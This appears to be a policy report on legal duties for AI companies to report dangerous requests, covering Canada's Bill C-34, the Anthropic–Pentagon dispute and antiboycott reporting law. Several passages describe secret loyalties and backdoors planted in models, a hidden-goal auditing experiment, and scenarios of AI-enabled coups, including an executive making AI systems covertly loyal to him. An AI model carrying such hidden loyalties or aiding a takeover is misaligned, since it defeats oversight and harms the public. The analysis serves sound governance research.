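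A warrant controls what the police may collect, but they need a lead before they can seek one. In June 2025, OpenAI knew about the chats and the police did not, so no officer could have asked a judge for them. A law could meet part of Hannaford's concern by requiring the company to report only that it had seen a serious threat, and from which account. The police would then need a warrant to read the conversation. Canadian courts might still have to decide whether this limited report was compatible with the Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

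### Whether discretion failed

British Columbia's government thinks OpenAI's discretion failed. In September 2026 it announced a lawsuit in California over the company's failure to notify the police, according to Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026). The family of one young victim had already sued OpenAI in the province's courts, alleging that it had a duty to report clear and imminent risks. Premier David Eby had called for a legal reporting threshold within two weeks of the shooting. He argued that a threshold would also help companies, because they could answer privacy complaints by saying they were only following the law.

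A company that sets its own reporting threshold has a reason to set it high, because reporting customers can cost it business, while strangers suffer most of the harm when it doesn't report. Successful lawsuits would change this incentive, but they would come years after the decision and only when somebody could trace the harm to a chat.

Still, the shooting does not show that a mandate would have worked better, because requiring companies to report is separate from setting the threshold for reporting. If Canada had passed a law in 2024 requiring companies to report "imminent and credible" threats, OpenAI's reviewers could have reached the same conclusion about the account and still complied with the law. OpenAI says it would have called the police without any law if it had adopted its later criteria a year sooner. A mandate would have helped only if Parliament had set a lower threshold than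 the company did, or if fear of a penalty had made the reviewers more willing to report.

Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, takes a position between Eby's and Geist's. She thinks the police should hear about real safety concerns "even if it's not imminent", as she said in paNOW's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). But she says sending them every suspicion is "just not workable", because they lack the capacity and much of the behaviour would turn out to be harmless. Any duty would therefore have to be narrow. Canada considered a police-reporting requirement in 2021 and dropped it after heavy criticism, and Laidlaw warns against treating this as an easy rule that lawmakers forgot to write.

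Dropping the imminence requirement would matter a great deal for approaches. Someone who asks for help with a pathogen may be months away from being able to use it, and a foreign officer who wants a model altered may not plan to exploit the change for years. An "imminent" threshold would exclude both. It is hard to say what should replace it. Laidlaw's standard depends on how worried the company is, and a staff debate about whether to call the police, like the one in June 2025, is one sign of real worry. If the law treated such a debate as proof that a report was due, companies would soon discourage staff from having one.

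### What Canada's bill would require

The Canadian government's proposal is closer to Geist's view than to Eby's. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which had its first reading on 10 June, would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and chatbots. The bill covers publicly available chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship and exceed a user threshold still to be set by regulation. The cabinet could add smaller chatbots that pose a significant risk. ChatGPT would very likely qualify, but a specialised protein-design tool probably would not.

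Section 48 requires chatbot operators to "act responsibly" by complying with the sections that follow. Section 51 applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or says that they intend to harm themselves or to do something that "could cause death or serious bodily harm" to somebody. The chatbot must then "immediately interrupt its interaction with the user" and direct the user to a crisis service. The service must suit the situation, be available at that moment and "permit the user to interact with a human being".

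Section 51 does not mention the police. If a user announced a plan to attack a school, the operator would have to offer the user a counsellor but would not have to tell anybody else. Section 52 requires operators to take any further measures that regulations set for these situations. A regulator might try to use this section to require calls to the police, although the bill deals with those calls elsewhere and in weaker terms.

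Under section 58, each operator must file a digital safety plan with the Commission. The plan must describe "the criteria and processes, if any," that the operator uses to decide whether to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or another force. The relevant content is anything that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that one person will kill or seriously injure another. Because of the words "if any", an operator with no criteria can comply by saying so. Operators must also publish the plan, with some information removed:

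| Information about notifying the police | Filed with the Commission | In the public version |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and processes, if any | Yes | Yes, unless they are trade secrets or confidential technical information |
| Number of notifications | Yes | Yes, unless disclosure could prejudice a criminal investigation |
| Names of the forces notified | Yes | Yes, unless disclosure could prejudice a criminal investigation |
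| Circumstances of each notification | Yes | No |

The exception for confidential information could defeat much of the purpose, since an operator might claim that its criteria are a technical secret. OpenAI would struggle to claim this about criteria already on its website, but a company that has published nothing could do so more easily.

The bill also goes beyond publication. Section 17 orders the Commission to issue guidelines on when an operator "should notify" the RCMP, what information it should provide and how. The guidelines would use the same test of reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury. Because the risk need not be imminent, the test is looser than OpenAI's and close to what Laidlaw asked for. The guidelines would be advisory, so an operator could depart from them, but the Commission would have the operator's own criteria on file and could see if they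 required more before notifying.

Under section 12, nothing in the act requires operators to search proactively for harmful content, which answers part of Geist's worry about surveillance. Other omissions are harder to explain. Social media companies would have to keep violent or terrorist content for a year after blocking it in Canada, but the chatbot division has no such rule, so the record of a refused request might be gone by the time anyone asked for it. Employees could complain to the Commission in confidence about how their employer carries out its duties, but calling the police would not be one of those duties, so a reviewer who disagreed with a decision like the one in June 2025 might have no grounds for a complaint.

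The bill is now before the House of Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). MediaPolicy.ca reports that the committee had one day of public testimony left by 5 December. The government has a majority, so the minister, Marc Miller, can decide which amendments succeed. The loudest arguments have been over a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hatred, and the police provisions may pass unchanged. A small amendment, deleting "if any", would have a large effect if it obliged every major chatbot company to have a rule for calling the police.

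### Approaches that do not come through a chatbot

The arguments from privacy and missing context are much weaker outside case 2. In case 1, a foreign intelligence officer offers an engineer money to alter a model. She learns of the offer directly, without scanning anyone's messages, and she knows what he asked for and what he was willing to pay. Reporting him would not discourage ordinary people from using a chatbot. Her company may still want discretion for other reasons. It may want time to find out whether he has approached her colleagues, or it may fear that a report would reveal a weakness in its security. These are better reasons for a short delay than for never reporting.

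A company's published rules could commit it to telling the national security police within a few days whenever a foreign official tries to recruit a member of staff, and to publishing the number of reports each year. But the numbers would be small. If the company published a total of one, an official who had tried to recruit an employee that year could infer that the employee had reported him. Bill C-34 suggests a way to avoid this by separating a full version for the regulator from a reduced one for the public, provided that the company could also leave the number out of the public version.

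Discretion works worst in case 4, because the chief executive who asks for a hidden loyalty may also be the person who applies the company's criteria. Publishing the criteria does little good unless someone else applies them, such as a committee of independent directors that the employee can approach directly. In case 3, discretion has an advantage over a duty to report only to the government, because the chief executive who has refused a senior official can choose not to send the report to that official's colleagues.

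## When a government is the one asking

A report about a government official may reach that official. In case 3, a senior official asks the chief executive of an AI company for a model with a hidden loyalty, and she refuses. If the law sends her report to the Department of Commerce, as the Moran bill would, it goes to a secretary whom the president can dismiss. The official may then learn what she wrote down and which of her colleagues know. The bill would also send urgent reports to ten members of Congress, but only through the department.

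The third position is that a reporting duty should include a recipient outside the executive branch, such as a congressional committee, a court or an independent auditor. Cases 1 and 2 hardly need such a recipient, since a government has strong reasons to catch a foreign spy or a would-be poisoner. Two research groups have published arguments that support this position, although both write mainly about checking models and discuss the reporting of requests only indirectly.

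### Who would ask

*AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of projects building the most capable AI models as the people most likely to use AI to seize control of a state. The paper argues that even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to turn up for work, so a coup can fail if too many of them refuse. AI systems good enough to replace them would remove this obstacle, and somebody who already runs an army, a government or an AI company is best placed to make that replacement.

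Part of this could happen openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country under military threat buys robots to replace its soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. None of these requests is secret, and each step looks like ordinary procurement, so a reporting duty limited to secret requests would not cover them.

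*AI Integrity*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, defines a secret loyalty as a model trained to scheme for an attacker's interests across many situations, without needing a specific trigger. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when it meets a particular phrase or condition. A statute that copied the paper's definition of a secret loyalty would not cover an official who asked for a backdoor, though a backdoor might serve him just as well.

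Forethought considers company leaders a greater danger here than officials or foreign states. A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to make the next generation of models loyal to the executive, without any other person knowing. A duty to report approaches can help only while the requester still needs another person to agree, so it would be useless in this case.

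Forethought's remedies are meant to stop any one person from controlling everything that matters. Forethought recommends that AI companies share information about what their models can do, the rules the models follow and how the companies use their computing power. It also recommends that several independent parties have access to the capabilities, that each company's security withstand its own senior executives, and that governments build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive branch. Reports of refused requests would be a natural addition to the shared information, since an official can bury a report more easily when one department holds the only copy.

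No such coup has happened, so the ranking of likely culprits rests on reasoning and invented scenarios. Forethought was also writing about AI far more capable than any available in April 2025, and it concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. For example, a president could press Congress to repeal a reporting duty, though the attempt would warn the public.

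### An auditor that answers to Congress

In *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, makes a narrower case about who checks the models that the US government uses. Federal agencies have good reason to check whether a model favours its developer or a foreign state, but no such reason to check whether it favours the officials who run those agencies. Yet according to the think tank, every institution now able to evaluate frontier models is part of the executive branch.

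The think tank wants Congress to create an evaluator inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, or in a new body with similar protection from the president. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models that agencies use, including ordinary commercial ones. It would report to Congress and publish its results where possible. The think tank wants independent researchers to start testing the commercial models before Congress acts.

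This evaluator would inspect models rather than collect reports, but each job would make the other easier. The foundation cites an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors succeeded only if they had access to the model's weights and training data; a team that could only question the model failed. If a company reported that an official had asked for a model that would favour him, the auditors would know which model to inspect and what to look for.

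The foundation also expects some companies to welcome the scrutiny, because they could then truthfully tell an official that any hidden loyalty would be detected. That would be true only if the auditors were very good, and an official who had read about the experiment might not believe it.

The GAO is more independent of the president than any department. The president appoints its head, the comptroller general, for a 15-year term, but only Congress can remove them. However, the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress could not give executive powers to an officer it can remove. The GAO could therefore receive reports and examine models, but it probably could not fine a company for failing to report. If the Justice Department imposed the fines instead, the executive branch would be enforcing a duty to report its own officials.

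### What a government can withhold

An official who asks an AI company for a favour has many ways to reward or punish it. The Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier AI companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department grants or withholds export licences for advanced chips, which matter to any American company that wants to train models in a data centre abroad. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce antitrust law, and security authorisations determine which products agencies may buy. The official need not mention any of this, because a chief executive with a merger under review already knows it.

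A company may also adjust a model to please an administration that has asked for nothing. The Foundation for American Innovation calls this ordinary behaviour in a heavily regulated industry. A duty to report approaches cannot cover it, because nobody has made one.

American courts have not settled how much pressure officials may put on a company. During the pandemic, officials in the Biden White House pressed social media companies to remove posts that the officials considered misinformation. President Biden accused Facebook of "killing people", and officials spoke publicly of antitrust action and changing section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Two states and several social media users sued. A district court and a federal appeals court concluded that the pressure was probably unconstitutional coercion.

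In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed those rulings without deciding whether the officials had gone too far. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, because they had not shown that particular officials caused the platforms to restrict their posts. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, the court had unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The rule against coercion is therefore reasonably clear, but it is hard to prove that official pressure caused a company to act.

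An AI company threatened by an official can sue because it is the direct target, but it may choose not to in order to keep its government contracts. If the company later complies, people who use the altered model would struggle, as the plaintiffs in *Murthy* did, to show that the official caused the change. This would be even harder if they never learned that the model had been altered. A dated report of the official's first request, held by someone outside the executive branch, could provide the evidence they need.

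### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government openly used its leverage against a company that had refused its demands. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had supplied defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 they began discussing a new deployment, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

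Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the military must be able to use the models for every lawful purpose, and that no supplier could veto its operations.

They also disagreed about what Anthropic had demanded. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that the company had wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He was referring to a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policy. The company also could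 not enforce that policy technically or see how the Pentagon was using the model.

The dispute became public even though no one had a duty to report it. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth published a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The same month, Amodei posted an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Newspapers also reported on the talks, citing unnamed sources. Both negotiators complained by email about the "noise".

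On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic to accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from Pentagon work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei published his refusal on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the designation as the first applied to an American company.

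Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it due process. She thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before he called it a danger. On 4 March, after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here". Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

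On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's concern that overly constrained models might shut down during military operations. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

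The judges in Washington differed over whether a supplier has to mean harm to count as a risk. The statute covers suppliers that might "manipulate" a system to "deny" its use. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority gave both words neutral meanings, so it considered what Anthropic did, regardless of why. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department thought unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, shares her concern.

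On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress may also intervene. In July, a defence bill contained language forbidding the designation of a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

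### Harm that the state calls lawful

Whether the Pentagon's request was a reportable approach depends on whose view of harm one accepts. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so in its view there was nothing to report. Anthropic answered that a use can be lawful and still dangerous when the law is out of date. Suppose an agency buys location records, shopping histories and social media posts about millions of people. No analyst could read them all, but a model could use them to profile every person in the country. Many people would call that mass surveillance, even though each purchase was legal.

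A duty that covered only unlawful requests would let the government's own lawyers decide much of what had to be reported. Covering whatever a company believed to be harmful would instead make reporting depend on the company's views. For example, Anthropic would have had to report an ordinary contract negotiation, while a competitor with different views would have had nothing to report after an identical meeting.

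The law could avoid part of this difficulty by covering only requests concealed from the people entitled to check them, like the one in case 3. The Pentagon openly demanded a contract term, and Hegseth published his policy, so this rule would leave the argument over "all lawful uses" to negotiation, elections and the courts. It would also miss Forethought's robot soldiers, whose obedience to the head of state is not concealed.

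The dispute also gives companies a reason to fear making a report. In the memorandum that justified the designation, Michael wrote that the risk Anthropic posed had grown when it began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". An official could say much the same of a company that reported him to Congress. A company that reports an official may therefore need protection from the government, its largest customer. The Moran bill's ban on using reports to punish developers would be useful in case 3 only if it clearly covered contracts, licences and designations like Anthropic's.

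### Orders that forbid a report

A government may also be able to make reporting illegal. Suppose the official in case 3 says his request is classified. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and people with access to classified work sign agreements not to disclose it. Some unauthorised disclosures are federal crimes. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law. But a chief executive who thinks an official has broken that rule takes a serious risk if she reports the request based on her own opinion.

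Section 798 of title 18 of the US Code punishes the disclosure of classified information about communications intelligence, but it already exempts information given to a congressional committee "upon lawful demand". The committee has to demand the information first, which it can't do if it doesn't know about the request. A reporting statute could solve this by making the demand in advance for every request of a certain kind.

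The FBI can use a national security letter to obtain customer records, such as names and billing information, from a communications company without a judge's approval. A senior FBI official can forbid the company to reveal the letter by certifying that disclosure may endanger national security, a person's safety, an investigation or diplomatic relations. The company may still tell its lawyers and the staff whose help it needs to comply, and it can ask a court to review the order. A national security letter cannot require a company to change a model, so this restriction would not stop the chief executive in case 3 from speaking. It could matter in case 2 if the FBI was already investigating the customer who had asked about a pathogen and had sent the company a letter. The company could still report the customer's request to a recipient other than the FBI, but it could not mention the letter.

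British law comes closer to case 3, because it can require changes to a product. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can serve a "technical capability notice" on a telecommunications operator, a term the act defines broadly. The notice obliges the operator to maintain the means to assist with surveillance warrants, which can include the ability to remove encryption the operator has applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice. The operator and its staff may not reveal that the notice exists, or what it requires, without the home secretary's permission.

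In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to the encrypted backups of users anywhere in the world. Apple did not confirm the order, but two weeks later it stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain. It also challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal refused to keep the bare details of the case secret. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Britain had agreed to withdraw the order. By October newspapers were reporting a new order limited to British users.

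The public learned of the first order through a leak, and American officials could object only afterwards. If an American law had required Apple to report the order to Congress, the company would have had to break either that law or the British secrecy requirement. To avoid this conflict, either Britain would have to permit the disclosure, perhaps under an agreement between the two governments, or the American law would have to exempt companies bound by foreign secrecy orders. Companies could easily abuse the exemption if they could invoke it without showing the order to anyone.

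### The case for confidential dealings

Governments have good reasons to keep talks with suppliers private. A defence ministry that asks for help finding flaws in a particular radar reveals which radar worries it. If every such request produced a report, officials would ask fewer questions or turn to suppliers that never objected. They might also build more of their models in government laboratories, where no outside company would see the request.

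Michael accused Anthropic of exploiting "ongoing good faith negotiations for Anthropic's own public relations". His complaint is weakened by Hegseth's public criticism of the company's position while the talks continued. Judges also hesitate to supervise military buying. When the Washington appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April, it was reluctant to manage "how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

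These arguments are much stronger against publishing reports than against sending them confidentially to someone outside the executive branch. Congress's intelligence committees already receive briefings on secret programmes. A small bipartisan group could learn of a request without a foreign government finding out which radar the ministry was worried about.

Any outside recipient has drawbacks. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and a legislator from the president's party might warn the requester. A court is harder for a president to influence, but judges only decide disputes that parties bring to them, and they have no staff to investigate a rumour. Information could also get out through whistleblower channels or assessors who work inside the companies, though each has limits.

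If the duty covered only requests to hide a model's purpose from those entitled to check it, most military purchases would not have to be reported, but a few legitimate requests still would. For example, an intelligence agency might expect foreign spies to steal a model and ask the company to plant a concealed flaw in it without telling anyone, including the board. The chief executive would have to report that request, and the outside recipient would have to decide whether the agency was telling the truth about its target.

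## Can a request alone trigger a duty? Evidence from trade and election law

A duty to report such requests, whether to the government or to someone outside it, would punish a company for keeping quiet about a request that it refused and that hurt nobody. American exporters have had a duty of this kind since the 1970s. If a foreign customer asks a US company to help boycott Israel, the company must tell the Department of Commerce, even if it refuses.

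Congress was responding to the Arab League's boycott of Israel and blacklisted foreign companies. The resulting "antiboycott" rules discourage Americans from joining any boycott of a friendly country unless the United States has approved the boycott, and they prohibit some kinds of cooperation. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, enforces the rules. Exporters challenged them in court in the 1980s and lost.

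### What counts as a request

The duty, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting requirements* (2024), covers a written or oral request to take "any action which has the effect of furthering or supporting" such a boycott. The request may be a clause in a purchase order, a question on a form or an instruction to a shipping agent.

Under the antiboycott rules, a company must report a boycott request "regardless of whether the action requested is prohibited or permissible", so it doesn't have to decide whether it could lawfully agree before it knows whether to report. This would be useful in AI, where the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on whether a lawful use might still be harmful. But the antiboycott rules can ignore legality because they cover only requests that serve a boycott of a friendly country. A duty to report requests for serious harm would be harder to define,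 because people disagree about what counts as serious harm.

The company has to report only if it "knows or has reason to know" that the request is meant to support a boycott. BIS explains this and other tests in 36 worked examples. In one group of examples, a boycotting country orders tractors and names the American company that must make the tyres. The tractor maker must report the order if it believes the buyer chose that company because the usual supplier is blacklisted. It does not have to report if it knows that the buyer likes the tyres, or if it has no reason to know why the buyer chose them.

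The same test would help in case 2, where an anonymous customer asks a chatbot about a pathogen. The company would have to report the question if the conversation gave it reason to know that the customer meant harm, but not merely because the subject was alarming. The test would be harder to apply here because a tractor maker knows the tyre market, while an AI company may know nothing about its customer except what he typed.

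The request must also relate to business that the company has or expects. A company that ignores an unsolicited invitation to bid need not report it, even if it contains a boycott clause. But if the company has sent a salesman to the country in the hope of future orders, it must report a boycott questionnaire that arrives later, whether or not it replies. This exemption spares companies from reporting junk mail. Including it in an AI law would be a serious mistake, because it would excuse the engineer in case 1 from reporting, since he never wanted the foreign officer's business and left the dinner without answering him.

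BIS exempts ten common types of request from reporting, including requests to use a particular shipping route, avoid ships under a certain flag, obey a country's laws in general, or state where goods were made. A company therefore need not report a request to certify that goods were made in France, but it must report a request to certify that they were *not* made in Israel.

The exemptions apply even when the purpose is fairly obvious. In one example, a bank letter requires the exporter to promise that its ship will not call at a port in the boycotted country on the way. The exporter doesn't have to report this request, because traders often use such terms for reasons unrelated to a boycott. BIS has accepted that it will miss some boycott requests in return for less paperwork and clearer rules. An AI law could do the same by exempting, for example, routine complaints about a biology filter,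 although a patient attacker would study the exemptions to avoid being reported.

### Filing a report

A company in the United States must report a boycott request by the end of the month after the calendar quarter in which it received the request. The report for a request received on 2 January is due by 30 April, or by 31 May if an American company's foreign office received it. That is quick enough for monitoring a boycott over many years but much too slow for responding to a foreign spy who may approach another engineer the following week.

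The report must include the relevant pages of any document that contains the request. It must also state whether the company has done what the customer asked or intends to. A company that has not decided must report its decision within ten business days of making it. If several documents in one transaction repeat a request, the company has to report only the first. The company must keep its records for five years, during which the department can demand them.

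The rules apply to individuals as well as companies. Anyone who receives a request can have someone else, such as a freight forwarder or a bank, report it, but remains liable if the report isn't made.

The public can inspect and copy the reports. A company may keep only the quantity, description and value of the goods confidential, and only if publishing them would put an American business at a competitive disadvantage. Commerce also sends summaries to the State Department, which can raise the matter with the governments concerned.

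Taxpayers must separately report boycott requests to the Treasury in their annual returns, and may lose tax benefits if they cooperated. *Antiboycott Compliance Enters a New Enforcement Era* (2026), a review by the law firm Gibson Dunn, warns that officials can readily spot inconsistencies between a company's two sets of filings. This is a modest argument for sending reports of AI approaches to two recipients even when nobody distrusts the government, because a company that wanted to hide an approach would have to deceive both.

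### Naming the requester

For decades, companies had to report the request and the country it came from, but not who had made it. BIS began requiring the requester's identity on 26 July 2023, as the law firm Miller & Company told its clients at the time. This allowed BIS to connect reports from different American companies about the same customer. The American state laws on AI incidents still don't require the requester's identity.

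In March 2024, BIS started publishing a list of the requesters. It includes private firms, banks and state bodies such as the Kuwait Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund. Americans may still trade with anybody on the list, but BIS (2024) says the list puts them on notice that a listed party is more likely to send them requests they must report. A requester can get off the list by certifying that it has stopped making such requests.

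An April 2025 update to the list added 30 names and removed 18. By then more than 65 entities had agreed to stop putting boycott terms in their dealings with Americans, according to BIS (2025). This is the best available evidence that reporting can change what requesters do. BIS has since updated the list about once a year instead of every quarter, according to Gibson Dunn.

A public list would work less well against most of the requesters in the four cases. The firms that asked to be removed from the antiboycott list wanted American suppliers and had little to lose by deleting a sentence from a form. A foreign intelligence service has no such reason to stop, and publishing its officer's name would tell him that the engineer had reported him. A list shared confidentially among AI companies might still help them recognise the anonymous customer in case 2 if he tried again. Because being wrongly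 named as a would-be poisoner is much worse than being wrongly named as a boycotter, that list would need a better safeguard against mistakes than the antiboycott list has, where BIS invites anyone listed in error to contact it.

### Volumes and penalties

Companies reported 2,166 boycott requests in fiscal year 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. Two-thirds of them, 1,431, came from Malaysia, and 232 came from members of the Arab League. Only 82 were for something the rules prohibited, while 2,002, or 92%, fell under exceptions that allow companies to comply.

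Commerce estimates that 412 respondents spend a total of 482 hours a year on the paperwork, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Dept Wants Scoop on Sneaky Foreign Boycott Bids*. A duty triggered by a request alone can evidently produce a regular flow of reports with little work for respondents, including reports of requests that companies were free to accept. However, most of the reports are of little use for catching prohibited requests.

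BIS fines companies for failing to report boycott requests even when it does not accuse them of helping a boycott. It fined Pratt & Whitney Component Solutions, a Michigan company, $48,750 for 13 violations (BIS, 2023). The company had failed to report a foreign customer's request not to send Israeli goods, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In January 2024, the rail equipment maker Wabtec paid $153,175 for failing to report 43 requests from Pakistan. More than half also concerned Indian goods, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce’s BIS Imposes Penalties for Failure to Report* (2024).

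The data-storage company Quantum paid $151,875 that September over 45 requests from a distributor in the United Arab Emirates. All 45 charges in the charging letter from BIS (2024) are for failing to report. In June 2026, MAAG Gala paid $67,500 for not reporting a clause in 18 purchase orders from one customer in Qatar. The orders totaled only about $115,000.

| Company | Year of penalty | Violations | Penalty | Penalty per violation |
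|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pratt & Whitney Component Solutions | 2023 | 13 | $48,750 | $3,750 |
| Wabtec | 2024 | 43 | $153,175 | $3,562 |
| Quantum | 2024 | 45 | $151,875 | $3,375 |
| MAAG Gala | 2026 | 18 | $67,500 | $3,750 |

BIS can fine a company up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Office of Antiboycott Compliance (OAC)*. These companies paid about 1% of the $374,474 figure. If reporting a request cost $300 in staff time, a company that cared only about money would report only if it thought silence carried more than an 8% chance of a $3,750 fine. Silence is somewhat riskier than the fine alone suggests, because BIS now requires companies that settle to publicly admit what they did.

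That chance is probably low. BIS averaged nearly seven antiboycott enforcement actions a year from 2007 to 2017 and about two a year from 2018 to 2022, according to *The Importance of Focusing on Antiboycott Enforcement*. Gibson Dunn counts five between January 2025 and September 2026 and describes this as an acceleration. Matthew Axelrod, who co-wrote the firm's review, ran enforcement at BIS when it toughened its policy, so he may be inclined to see the policy as a success. In fiscal year 2025, the agency collected a single antiboycott penalty, of $44,750, out of $108 million in civil penalties.

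Most of the known offenders also disclosed their own violations, including Quantum, Pratt & Whitney Component Solutions and all four companies that settled in 2026. Commerce expects about 15 businesses a year to do so, according to PolicyRisk (2026). These cases show that some companies take the duty seriously enough to disclose violations, but they reveal very little about companies that never looked for unreported requests, or found some and didn't disclose them. Nobody knows how many boycott requests Americans receive, so the 2,166 reports could represent nearly all of them or a small fraction.

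The evidence on deterrence has a similar gap. In fiscal year 2025, about a third of the originally prohibited requests (42) were amended into something the rules allowed, so foreign customers do often give way. But they may have done so because the American company could not legally agree, not because it had to report them. The 65 entities that promised to stop are better evidence that reporting itself deters requests, though they may have dropped the written clause and started screening suppliers by telephone instead.

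### Proposed arms sales

The State Department's arms-export rules contain a shorter and stricter duty. They prohibit anyone from selling or proposing to sell weapons to certain countries, including Iran and North Korea, without a licence, which the department will normally refuse. Under section 126.1(e) of title 22, anyone who "knows or has reason to know" of a "proposed, final, or actual sale" or transfer must immediately inform the department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). An earlier version covered only a "proposed or actual sale, or transfer" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012).

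This duty applies before any weapon has moved, and it has no quarterly deadline. It is broader than the antiboycott duty in one respect, because it depends on what a person knows rather than on who received the request. An accountant who learns that a colleague is negotiating with Iran must report it, even if nobody asked the accountant for anything. A similar rule for AI would cover an employee in case 4 who overheard the chief executive asking somebody else for a model with a hidden loyalty.

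It is less clear whether the arms rule covers a refusal. If an Iranian buyer asks for missile parts and the manufacturer immediately says no, a lawyer could argue that the buyer proposed a purchase but nobody proposed a sale. The antiboycott rule avoids this argument by using the word "request". An AI law that required companies to report "proposed" misuse would be open to the same dispute in case 1, because only the officer proposed anything.

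### Foreign offers to political campaigns

In 2019, Democrats in Congress tried to create a duty that more closely resembles the one proposed for AI companies. American campaigns could not legally solicit or accept foreign help, but a campaign that turned down an offer did not have to report it. On 12 June, President Trump said he would not alert the FBI if a foreign government offered him damaging information about an opponent. The next day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Foreign Influence Reporting in Elections (FIRE) Act. Two other bills differed slightly in approach.

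| Bill | Who would have had to report | What they would have reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE Act | Presidential campaigns | Foreign nationals' attempts to donate to the campaign or coordinate with it | Blocked in the Senate in June and July 2019 |
| Duty To Report Act | Campaigns, candidates and their families | Any offer of illegal foreign assistance | Blocked in the Senate in July 2019 |
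| SHIELD Act | Political committees | Offers of illicit help from foreign governments, foreign parties and their agents | Passed the House in October 2019 but never got a Senate vote |

Reports under all three would have gone to both the FBI and the Federal Election Commission. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who introduced the Duty To Report Act, summed up the idea as "If you see something, say something", according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2019).

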